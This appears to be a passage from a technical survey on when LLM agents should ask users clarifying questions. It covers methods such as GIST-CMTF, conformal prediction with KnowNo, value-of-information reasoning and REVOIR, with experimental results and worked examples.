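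The effects are optimistic, though, because `goal_specified` becomes true once the user has replied, and a real user might answer "just deal with it". Suresh Babu and Shukla acknowledge that real answers may be incomplete or contradictory and may take several turns.

### What the GIST-CMTF experiment found

The experiment used 120 synthetic tasks involving calendars, email, files, contacts and permissions, with simulated tools that always returned the same results. Forty requests stated the goal explicitly, 40 were ambiguous, 30 lacked a necessary detail, and for the remaining 10, the correct next step was to ask. Seven language models attempted every task under six methods, for a total of 5,040 runs.

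| Method | How it gets its goal | Tools shown per step | Success | Wrong-goal execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | Infers none | 32 | 53.5% | 0% |
| State-aware | Infers none; shows tools whose preconditions hold | 8.1 | 56.4% | 0% |
| Top goal | Always accepts the highest score | 1 | 80.1% | 19.4% |
| Semantic goal | Picks the goal description closest to the request | 1 | 82.9% | 16.7% |
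| GIST-CMTF | Accepts the highest score or asks | 1 | 97.0% | 2.5% |
| Gold goal | Receives the right answer | 1 | 99.5% | 0% |

Almost all the benefit of checking the top goal before accepting it came from ambiguous requests. On those, the top-goal method pursued a wrong goal in 46.8% of runs, compared with 2.1% for GIST-CMTF, which checks first. The check brought no benefit on requests with a missing detail, where the top-goal method succeeded in 99.5% of runs and GIST-CMTF in 98.6%.

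The semantic-goal method shows that a capable model helps little once something else has fixed the wrong goal. The method completed 83.3% of the tasks whether it used Claude Opus 4.8 or the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It reached a wrong goal in half of all ambiguous runs, and both models apparently followed the same wrong goals to the end.

The top two methods in the table score zero for wrong-goal execution because they infer no goal, and the definition compares an inferred goal with the intended one. The zeros therefore don't mean that showing an agent more tools prevents wrong-goal execution. With all tools visible, 28.6% of the ambiguous runs failed. Some of those agents may well have done something the user didn't want, but the experiment would have counted that as another kind of failure.

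GIST-CMTF's caution led it to ask a needless question in 16.8% of the runs with an explicit goal. It also pursued a wrong goal in 5% of those runs, while the semantic-goal method never did. These errors make up about 14 of GIST-CMTF's 21 remaining wrong-goal runs, so most of the remaining errors came from clear requests. The rule cannot prevent them because it only reacts to doubt in the scores, and a wrong goal with a score of 0.9 passes both tests.

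Two features of the experiment probably make the method look better than it would in practice. First, the goals came from a closed list, so no user wanted something the system didn't already include. Second, the ambiguous requests used verbs such as "handle", "take care of" and "deal with". Suresh Babu and Shukla give two of these as examples of vague verbs for a detector to look for, so a simple word list might have found many of the ambiguous requests. A request like "Sort out Thursday with Tom" would be a harder test.

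Third, the average gain comes largely from weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the seven, completed 97.5% of the tasks with all 32 tools visible and no filtering. Its success rate fell to 88.3% when it was forced to follow the top-scoring goal, and rose to 100% with GIST-CMTF, a gain of three tasks over no filtering. Haiku 4.5 went from 29.2% with no filtering to 98.3% with GIST-CMTF. A designer using a current frontier model has less to gain from the filter, and could see a sizable drop in success by using it without the goal check.

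### Setting the cutoff from past cases

The threshold of 0.6 in the email example was arbitrary. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold using past cases with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applies it to robots that take instructions through a language model. In the standard example for its system, KnowNo, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

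KnowNo works in four steps.

1. The model proposes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers the resulting multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Using single letters avoids the problem that longer descriptions get lower probabilities.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 calibration scenarios and label the right option in each. For every scenario they calculate 1 minus the score of the right option, which is large when the model was doubtful about the truth.
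3. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε and sort the 400 numbers. If ε is 0.15, the method takes the number in position ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341, counting from the smallest. If that number is 0.7, the cutoff is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.3. If exactly one is left it acts, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With the email scores, a cutoff of 0.3 keeps both drafting (0.45) and archiving (0.35), so the agent asks. But a different calibration set might give a cutoff of 0.4, which would keep only drafting. The agent would then draft without asking, even though the threshold rule would have rejected a score of 0.45.

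The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, so its number is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401. The chance that it ranks in the first 341 is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. When it does, the right option is still in the set of options, and the person picks it. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues adjust ε slightly to be 99% sure that the particular set they collected is good enough. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest score that any correct step in the sequence received.

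The method is attractive because it works even when the model's scores are inaccurate, though with a worse model the system has to ask for help more often. In tests on kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, it asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which had an odd bias towards options D and E. The plan was right in 87% of cases with either model. The real robot, using PaLM-2L, completed 76% of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Without help, the robot's plans were right 62% of the time.

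But the guarantee depends on new requests resembling the calibration requests. An agent calibrated on one office's email has no guarantee in another office, or in the same office after people learn to phrase requests differently. The guarantee also requires that the user answer correctly and that the text given to the model mention every relevant object.

Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is about average success. If 85% of requests are clear and the model gets all of them right, an agent could meet its target without asking any questions and still be wrong about every ambiguous request. *Conf-Gen* (2026) instead uses calibration to guarantee, with a probability the designer chooses, that the final version of a question is unambiguous. Its chatbot asks for clarification until a score for the question's ambiguity is low enough. In a test on a public collection of questions and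 clarifications, the chatbot had to ask more clarifying questions to reach a higher probability.

### Conformal prediction in the kitchen

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods like KnowNo can tell an ambiguous instruction from a clear one. They wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions with the help of language models and checked them by hand. In one pair, the kitchen contains a ceramic mug and a glass mug, and the robot must make coffee and pour it either "into a ceramic mug" (clear) or "into a mug" (ambiguous).

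They expect the robot to ask whenever the choice depends on the user's preference, as with the mugs, but only rarely when common sense settles it, as with which appliance toasts bread. An obvious question is less of a nuisance when safety is at stake. They base this on Grice's maxims, under which a person who wants unwashed vegetables in a salad should say so.

Three of the tested methods, KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP, used conformal prediction. LAP also accounts for whether an action is possible and safe. LofreeCP samples several answers and counts how often each appears, so it doesn't need the model's internal probabilities. The study calibrated on 100 instructions and tested on 800, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models.

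The robots mostly either never asked or always asked, whatever the instruction. With GPT-4, the three conformal methods kept more options for the ambiguous member of a pair than for the clear one in only 15% to 20% of pairs, and the highest rate with any model was 44%. Where the mugs or other objects were ambiguous, the options the methods kept overlapped by less than 20% with those that annotators had marked. A much simpler method, which has the model label its one choice "Certain" or "Uncertain", usually captured the intended action more often than the conformal methods did. But it was no better at distinguishing the ambiguous member of a pair from the clear one, and with GPT-4 it did so in only 3% of pairs.

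Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to the scores. The models, especially the GPT models, gave nearly all of the total score to their first choice, so the second mug rarely passed the cutoff. When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on the original data, which has simple one-step tasks and three or four objects per scene, it did about as well as originally reported. The method seems to work on the kind of scene it was designed for and to lose most of its value in a crowded kitchen. All four models are now old, and a current one might distinguish the mugs easily. However, with any model, a guarantee of average success does not ensure that the method notices ambiguity.

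### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent shopping for a black leather wallet may be unsure which of 40 similar wallets to pick. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because it doesn't have the user's size. If both report only a confidence of 0.5, a program can't use that number to determine that the first agent should keep looking and the second should ask the user.

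*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model report two numbers. Action confidence is how likely the next step is to help, given the agent's understanding of the task. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. The model reports request uncertainty before choosing an action, and if it is 0.5 or more, the model has to ask for clarification. The method only changes the prompt, so it works with commercial models that don't expose their internal probabilities.

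To test it, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two standard benchmarks. In WebShop, a simulated shop, the removed details were words such as "black" and "leather". In ALFWorld, a simulated household, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The table shows how many of the incomplete requests each model asked about, and how many of the requests it asked about were incomplete.

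| Model | Shop: incomplete requests caught | Shop: questions that were justified | Household: incomplete requests caught | Household: questions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.5% | 26.7% | 48.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70.0% | 54.7% | 92.9% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.5% | 24.5% | 72.9% | 71.4% |

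Half the requests were incomplete, so about half of the questions asked at random would be justified. In the shop, only GLM-4.7 did clearly better than that. GPT-5.1 rarely asked, and when it did, the request was usually complete. The labels may partly explain these results, because even a shopping request labeled complete can leave out something a buyer would care about.

In nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, two numbers still did better than one on a score that combines the two percentages. The exception was DeepSeek on the household benchmark, where adding the second number also coincided with a fall in completed tasks from 54.0% to 22.9%.

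Matsnev argues that the extra reporting uses up reasoning that the model needs for the task. Across all models and five benchmarks, average success fell from 28.6% when models reported one number to 27.0% when they reported two. With about 2,500 runs per method, that difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.1's drop from 32.1% to 19.2% on a test that uses replicas of real websites is harder to attribute to chance. In some of the failed runs, the model debated at length whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to what to do.

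No threshold suited every model. In the household setting, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 caught from 48.4% to 3.7%, but the same change gave DeepSeek its best result. A designer who changes the underlying model would have to choose the threshold again.

### Doubt about the fields of a tool call

A tool call has fields to fill in, such as a recipient or a date, and many of them accept only certain values. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use this to measure doubt without having the model rate its own confidence. Each field of a possible call gets a certainty:

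- 1 if the field has a value
- 1/n if it is empty and n values are still possible
- a tiny number, 0.0001 in their experiments, if it is empty and could hold anything

The certainty of a call is the product of the certainties of its arguments. If a user asks for a meeting room without saying which of three rooms or which of two free times, the certainty is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The agent makes the call if the best candidate's certainty reaches a threshold, and otherwise it considers asking a question.

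The advantage is that the possible values come from data rather than from the wording of the request. In the paper's example, a user with two contacts named Alex says "call Alex from work". An agent that considers only the words might ask which Alex. But only one Alex has a work number, so one value remains, the certainty is 1, and the agent places the call. The user also wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number, so two values remain. An agent that silently used the default would have texted her work phone.

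Suri and colleagues tested their agent with GPT-4o on simulated users who wanted help with tasks such as editing documents, booking trips and trading shares. On ambiguous requests, 59.7% of its tool calls were fully correct, and it asked 1.39 questions per task. An ordinary agent with a tool for asking questions got 42.9% right and asked 2.68 questions. Telling the ordinary agent about the tools' fields and their possible values raised its score to 55.7%, so much of the gain came from using that information. On explicit requests, which left nothing out, Suri and colleagues' agent still asked 1.08 questions per task.

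Some of the method's simplifications will produce such errors. It treats all remaining values as equally likely, even if the user has texted Maya at work every day this year. It also treats fields as independent. If a traveller could mean any of three cities, and each city has one airport, there are only three possibilities, but the method counts city and airport as separate empty fields and gives a certainty of 1/9 instead of 1/3.

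A more serious problem is that the language model decides which fields are empty. Suri and colleagues aim to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's own uncertainty, but if the model fills in an invented date, that field has a certainty of 1. They acknowledge that models often invent missing values.

The method can also overlook the ambiguity that GIST-CMTF was built for. Once the agent knows which message the user means, the calls to archive it and to summarize it are both complete, and each has a certainty of 1. As written, the agent's procedure checks only whether the best call is certain enough, so the agent would carry out one of the two without noticing that the other is equally certain.

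The same measure can serve as a training signal. Suri and colleagues gave small models larger rewards for correct tool calls when certainty was high and for questions when certainty was low. They tested the models on When2Call, where a model must choose between asking, calling a tool, declining and answering directly. When a model with 3 billion parameters had to respond in its own words, its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% after training without the certainty measure. But when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible responses, accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.9%. The training seems to have changed the model's responses more than the choices implied by its probabilities, which is one more reason to be careful with detectors that use those probabilities.

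### What gets past each detector

The detectors fail on different requests, as four examples show. The entries follow from how each method works, and nobody has run this comparison as an experiment.

| Request | Threshold and margin | Conformal prediction | Request uncertainty | Certainty of fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take care of this email" | Asks if the scores are low or close | Asks if several readings pass the cutoff | Asks if the model finds the wording vague | Can miss it, because several calls are complete |
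| "Text Maya", who has two numbers | Sees one clear goal; the planner has to find the gap | Asks if both numbers are among the options and pass | Asks if the model knows about both numbers | Asks, unless the model fills in a default |
| A request for something outside the list of goals | Misses it if a listed goal scores high | Can catch it through option E | Can catch it, since it needs no list | Misses it if a wrong tool's fields are all full |
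| "Find all users", meaning those aged 18 to 34 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, or asks about every optional filter |

Combining methods would cover some of these gaps. Scoring possible goals could catch the vague email request, and checking the fields of the chosen tool could catch Maya's two numbers. The agent would also ask more needless questions, since a false alarm from either method would interrupt the user, and whether a question is worth the interruption is a separate decision.

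All four methods also rely on a language model to produce the score, list of options, estimate or filled-in field they use, so a model that is confidently wrong can make all of them fail at once. Running the agent several times and comparing the results avoids relying on stated confidence, but it can't help with "find all users" either, because every run would return the same complete list. The user would have to notice that the list was too long.

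## Deciding whether to ask or act

An agent that is unsure what the user wants doesn't always need to ask. If one action suits every likely goal, a question only takes up the user's time. But a question may be worth asking, even when the agent is 90% sure of the goal, if a wrong guess would mean emailing a client by mistake. The decision therefore depends on how likely each candidate goal is, how good or bad each action would be under each goal, and how much trouble a question would cause. The value of information, an idea from 1960s decision theory, combines these factors in one calculation.

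### Questions as moves in a game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the assistance game, the kind of model behind CLIPS, and uses θ for the part of the reward that only the human knows. The human and the robot both know the prior probability of each θ, and each sees the other's actions. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

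Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt this game to conversation. The moves now include messages, such as requests, questions, answers and corrections, and θ is the user's intention. The shared reward is the value of the final result to a user with that intention, minus penalties for the user's effort in reading questions and writing answers, and for wrong results. The agent should ask a question when doing so raises the expected reward. It gets no reward for learning θ itself, so if it finds an action that is equally good under every goal, it can earn the full reward without knowing which goal the user had.

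Solving such a game exactly is rarely possible. Most earlier studies used around ten possible rewards or fewer, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10⁴⁰⁰. The two players' strategies also depend on each other. The user's best message depends on what the agent believes, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the agent learns from a message depends on the user's whole strategy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid this circular dependence by fixing a model of how users behave. They also look only one step ahead, comparing acting now with asking one question and then acting.

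### The value of information

Let P(g) be the weight of goal g, and let U(a, g) be the value of action a to a user with that goal. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

V(now) = maxₐ Σ P(g) U(a, g)

where Σ adds up the goals and max picks the best action. An answer r would change the weights to P(g | r) and let the agent choose again. The agent doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible ones:

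V(after) = Σ P(r) × maxₐ Σ P(g | r) U(a, g)

The value of information is V(after) − V(now). The agent should ask if this difference is larger than the cost of the question.

An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. Leaving aside the time and effort of asking, its value can't be negative, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an agent that updates its weights correctly and has the same actions available before and after the answer. Language models don't always meet those conditions. The general-purpose models that Fang and colleagues tested did worse on one collection of requirements after asking questions.

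*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same idea to grade agents' questions. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, turns each task into an optimization problem in which a human operator knows facts that the agent's records lack. For each fact, a solver calculates how much worse the plan could turn out if the agent doesn't learn it, so no annotator has to judge whether a question was worth asking. The benchmark also includes control facts that don't change the best plan.

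### Two requests with the same uncertainty

Suppose an agent has written a reply and gives a weight of 0.6 to the possibility that the user wants a draft and 0.4 to the possibility that the user wants it sent. The right result is worth 1. A draft is worth 0.6 to a user who wanted the reply sent, because they only have to press a button. Sending a reply that the user wanted to review first is worth -5.

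| Action | User wants a draft (0.6) | User wants it sent (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Send | −5 | 1 | −2.6 |

A reliable answer would let the agent get the right result every time, for a value of 1. The answer therefore adds 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, and asking is a mistake if the question's drawbacks outweigh that gain.

Suppose the agent is choosing between archiving the message and sending a reply, with the same weights. Archiving a message that needed a reply has a loss of 1, because the sender gets no reply.

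| Action | User wants it archived (0.6) | User wants a reply sent (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Send | −5 | 1 | −2.6 |

Here the answer is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, five times as much, although the agent is no less certain about the goal. Information gain, which measures only the reduction in uncertainty, is the same in both cases. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, of

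−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits

and a reliable answer reduces it to zero.

A confidence threshold has the same limitation. Under Suresh Babu and Shukla's rule, with the earlier threshold of 0.6 and margin of 0.2, the agent would act without asking in both cases. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should keep asking until the weight on drafting reaches 75% when the alternative is sending, and until the weight on archiving reaches 95% when the alternative is sending, so no single threshold suits both cases.

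Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, similarly object that thresholds need tuning for each task and ignore the stakes. Their agents weigh the expected gain from asking a question against the effort it requires from the user, in settings from casual games to medical diagnosis.

The method's own weakness is that someone has to supply the values. If archiving the wrong message did no harm, because the user would reply the next morning anyway, the answer would be worth 0.4 instead of 0.8. Unhelpful answers also reduce the value of asking. If one user in five replies "just deal with it" whatever their goal, the two questions are worth 0.13 and 0.64.

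### Choosing questions by information gain

Information gain is easier to calculate because it doesn't require assigning a value to each result. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) uses it to choose between possible questions. The paper treats a request as ambiguous if the user would reject some of the solutions that meet its stated requirements. Each answer adds a requirement and removes the solutions that don't meet it.

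If all the remaining solutions are equally likely and every answer is truthful, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. With 20 solutions, a question that divides them 10 and 10 yields 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single solution from the rest yields 0.29 bits on average. Questions with more possible answers can yield more. The agent could even list every solution and ask which is right, but Kobalczyk and colleagues note that the user would then have to examine them all.

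Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a varied set of solutions that fit the request so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each question, it works out what the answer would be if each solution were the right one.
4. It asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.
5. It adds the user's answer to the request and starts again.

The method relies on models being better at writing solutions than at judging questions. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method in an animal guessing game, with 20 sampled animals and five candidate questions per turn. A score of 10 meant the model's first guess was right, and 0 meant the animal wasn't among its ten guesses. After ten questions, GPT-3.5 scored 6.2 with this method and 4.9 when it just wrote one question per turn.

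GPT-4o-mini scored 6.8 and 5.5, but it scored 6.6 when it wrote five questions and picked the best by its own judgment, so the calculation added little for the better model once it had several questions to choose from. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities, instead of treating them as equally likely, lowered the scores to 4.1 for GPT-3.5 and 6.0 for GPT-4o-mini.

In programming tasks, the questions were test cases, as in TiCoder, and a simulated user confirmed or rejected them by running a reference program. On 48 tasks from HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, GPT-3.5's success rate rose to 85.6% with four tests chosen using the calculation, compared with 70.8% with tests it wrote without it. GPT-4o-mini showed a smaller difference on HumanEval (81.5% compared with 79.6%) than on the harder APPS problems (75.3% compared with 62.9%). Some of the gain may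 not come from resolving ambiguity, since a worked example helps a model even when the instructions are clear.

Kobalczyk and colleagues do not settle how an agent should recognize that a request is ambiguous or when it should stop asking questions. Their formula subtracts a penalty from the information gain, but they kept the penalty constant in their experiments. Using the formula to decide when to stop would also require deciding how many bits of information justify a given amount of the user's time.

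An agent that chooses questions by information gain can also ask the less useful one. Suppose the user writes "Accept the invitation in this email", and the email offers two dates. From the user's calendar, the agent infers that Tuesday is 90% likely to be the right date and Thursday 10%. Accepting the right date is worth 1, and accepting the wrong one is worth −1. The user is also equally likely to want a formal or a friendly tone, but the wrong tone lowers the value by only 0.1. Asking about the tone gains 1 bit and raises the expected value by 0.05, while asking about the date gains 0.47 bits and raises it by 0.2. The agent would therefore ask about the tone, even though asking about the date is more useful.

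### Training a model to ask informative questions

Calculating information gain for every candidate question takes many calls to the model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model, the clarifier, to produce informative questions directly. It works alongside an agent in τ-Bench, a simulation of customer service for a retailer and an airline. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent.

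During training, the researchers know the user's true goal G\*, written out as a sentence. They reward a question Q and its answer A by how much the exchange raises the model's probability for that sentence, given the conversation x:

R = (1/L) × [log P(G\* | x, Q, A) − log P(G\* | x)]

L is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the goal, and dividing by it stops long goals from dominating. Staying silent scores zero. In one example, a customer wants to exchange sneakers and charge any difference to a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange scored −0.05, because it revealed nothing new and made the conversation longer. Asking how the customer wanted to pay revealed the gift card's number and scored 0.65.

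The training algorithm samples eight possible questions at the same point in a conversation, has a simulated user answer each, and makes the questions with above-average rewards more likely. At first the clarifier learned to keep asking "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" because the cooperative simulator responded by revealing the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues therefore trained it with a stricter simulator that answers vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all."

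The trained clarifier had 1.7 billion parameters. Across five agents, it raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task and adding 0.3 steps. An untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters asked 2.6 questions and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, both clarifiers raised success to almost 40%, so training mainly reduced the number of questions there, from 2.7 to 0.7. The largest gains were in the airline tasks, which the clarifier hadn't trained on, but there were only 50 of them.

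The reward weights every token of the goal equally, so a long card number can affect it more than the one word that separates an exchange from a return. The reward also ignores how harmful a mistake would be. In one failed airline task, a customer asked for a cabin upgrade "up to \$600", a limit that could have applied to the upgrade alone or to the total fare. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which, because the clarifier runs only after a tool call. An agent that considered the value of the answer would have had a reason to ask before buying.

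### REVOIR

REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues presented in September 2026, estimates the value of information using a language model and no extra training. The name stands for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. In their question-answering experiment, it takes these steps at each turn:

1. The model proposes and weights five possible intentions.
2. The model writes the answer it would give now. A separate call scores this answer from 0 to 10 under each intention, and the weighted average estimates the value of acting.
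3. The model proposes five questions. For each one, it plays a user with each intention and writes that user's reply. It then updates the weights, writes a new final answer and scores it. The average of these scores, minus the cost of the messages, estimates the value of asking.
4. If the best question has a higher value than acting, the agent asks it and returns to the first step. Otherwise it gives its answer.

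Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected value after the user replies, without subtracting the expected value of acting now. The last step compares the two values, so the decision is the same as if they had subtracted.

Choosing questions by information gain is a special case of this method. If the designer replaces the score for a good result with the logarithm of the weight on an intention, REVOIR asks the question that most reduces its uncertainty. The researchers compared the full method with this version, which shows fairly directly what scoring the results adds.

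The cost function in this experiment penalizes message length. The penalty is zero up to a limit, by default 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, and then rises to 1 at twice the limit. A short question therefore has no penalty, even at an inconvenient moment, so the agent keeps asking short questions as long as it expects any improvement. A designer would have to add a fixed penalty for each question to protect the user from interruptions.

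### How well REVOIR worked

The question-answering test used CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several documented readings. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. A language model played the user, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The columns on the right show results when the user could correct a wrong answer and let the agent try again.

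| Method | Questions, one final answer | Grade | Questions and corrections, user may correct | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Asks until uncertainty is low | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, default word limits | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, four times the limits | 9.06 | 0.536 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
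| REVOIR, default word limits | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, four times the limits | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| Knows the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

ReAct is a widely used method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions and decides when to ask. REVOIR's main advantage over ReAct with this model was asking fewer questions. With the default limits, it asked about half as many and got almost the same grade. A compute-heavy version of ReAct, which took a majority vote over 20 samples, got the highest grade with one final answer, 0.564.

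The difference in quality was clearer with larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR earned higher grades than every version of ReAct when the first answer was final. The methods that only reduce uncertainty earned grades close to REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4-mini decide when to ask. Above the "low" reasoning setting, the ReAct version asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to write its answer.

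The grader didn't penalize extra names, so Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could list the actors from several versions of the film without asking anything. These direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. Such a list can be a sensible reply to a factual question, but an email agent can't both archive a message and leave it in the inbox.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on ADAPT, where an agent prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. All the methods in the next table used Llama-3.1-70B and were tested with users new to the agent.

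| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, weights on whole sets of preferences | 36.4% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, a probability for each preference | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| The same, with other users' preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

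REVOIR satisfied more preferences with two questions than another agent did with 22, but its value calculation doesn't explain all of that advantage. Most of the improvement came from giving each preference its own probability, so that one answer about milk didn't require the model to reconsider a complete profile. Examples of other people's preferences helped further. When REVOIR had no examples and put its weights on whole sets of preferences, it did no better than ReAct with the same number of questions.

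Looking only one step ahead is another limitation. Suppose an agent is asked to send a confidential file to one of four equally likely people. Sending it to the right person is worth 1, sending it to a wrong one is worth −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. A yes-or-no question that rules out two people still leaves a 50% chance of a mistake, so the agent would do nothing after either answer, and the question appears worthless. Two such questions would identify the recipient and together be worth 1. Information gain works better here because each question provides 1 bit. The agent could also ask an open question, such as "Who is it for?"

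REVOIR can't yet mix questions freely with other work, and in the breakfast test it had to ask all its questions before it started to cook. All the users were simulated, though some were difficult. When users answered a fifth of the questions with a dismissive reply such as "Just go with your best guess", REVOIR still scored highest in the tests with one final answer.

### When the user can correct the agent

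An agent can also learn what the user wants by acting. If it archives a message and the user objects, the objection reveals the goal just as an answer to a question would. The agent should therefore compare asking first with acting and then accepting any correction.

In the archive-or-send case, suppose the user always notices a wrongly archived message and the agent can then send the reply without harm. If answering a question takes effort c, asking first is worth 1 − c. If correcting the agent takes effort k, archiving first is worth 1 − 0.4k, because the user has to correct it only 40% of the time. When a correction takes as much effort as an answer, archiving first is better, even though the answer was worth 0.8 when no correction was possible. Asking first is better only if a correction takes more than 2.5 times as much effort as an answer.

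This changes if the user might not notice. Let d be the chance that the user notices the mistake, and let a question and a correction each cost 0.1. Archiving first is then worth

0.6 + 0.4 × [0.9d − (1 − d)] = 0.2 + 0.76d

while asking first is worth 0.9. The user would have to notice more than 92% of wrongly archived messages for archiving first to be better. The argument also fails for sending, since a correction can't recall a reply that the client has already read.

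REVOIR accounts for possible corrections when it calculates the value of acting. To save computation, it estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely intention, so a top weight of 0.6 implies a 40% chance. In the CondAmbigQA test with the default limits, allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's questions from 1.94 to 1.00 per conversation, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, to 2.24. With four times the limits, allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's total from 5.57 to 3.85, but increased the total for the information-gain version and for ReAct.

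The researchers also checked whether real people would correct the agent when the simulated user did. Nine people from their university read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The readers agreed with 64 of the simulator's 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six cases where readers accepted an answer the simulator had rejected, the answer conflicted with the user's intended meaning. A method that relies on corrections will miss such errors, because the user sees nothing to correct.

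An agent should also be careful about treating silence as approval. If users notice four out of five wrongly archived messages, silence raises the weight on archiving from 60% to 88%. If they notice only one in five, the weight rises only to 65%.

### One person, several agents

Unlike in the cases so far, the burden of a question depends on when an agent asks it if one person supervises several agents, because answering one makes the others wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that have both stopped to ask the same developer a question. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

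An October 2026 paper models agents that each have one task and are missing one fact. For example, an agent buying supplies for a manager might not know the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, the agent can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing prices. It can also submit a question and continue with either activity while it waits. If it finds the fact before getting an answer, it withdraws the question. The person it asks is available in some periods and answers at most one question in each. The model penalizes delays, searches, notifications and answers.

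Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because the fact may not be in the records at all. Let p be the initial probability that it is there, and α the chance that one search finds it if so. After k failures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next search succeeds:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second, 14% for the third and 4% for the fifth. An agent that has asked and has no other work should keep searching as long as

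q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where η is the cost of an answer, w the cost of each period of delay, a the chance that the person is available in a given period, and c the cost of a search. The bracket contains what a successful search saves, namely the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. If η and w are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the agent should search until it has failed five times.

The penalty for notifying the person determines when the agent should first ask. In the same example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty is at most 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

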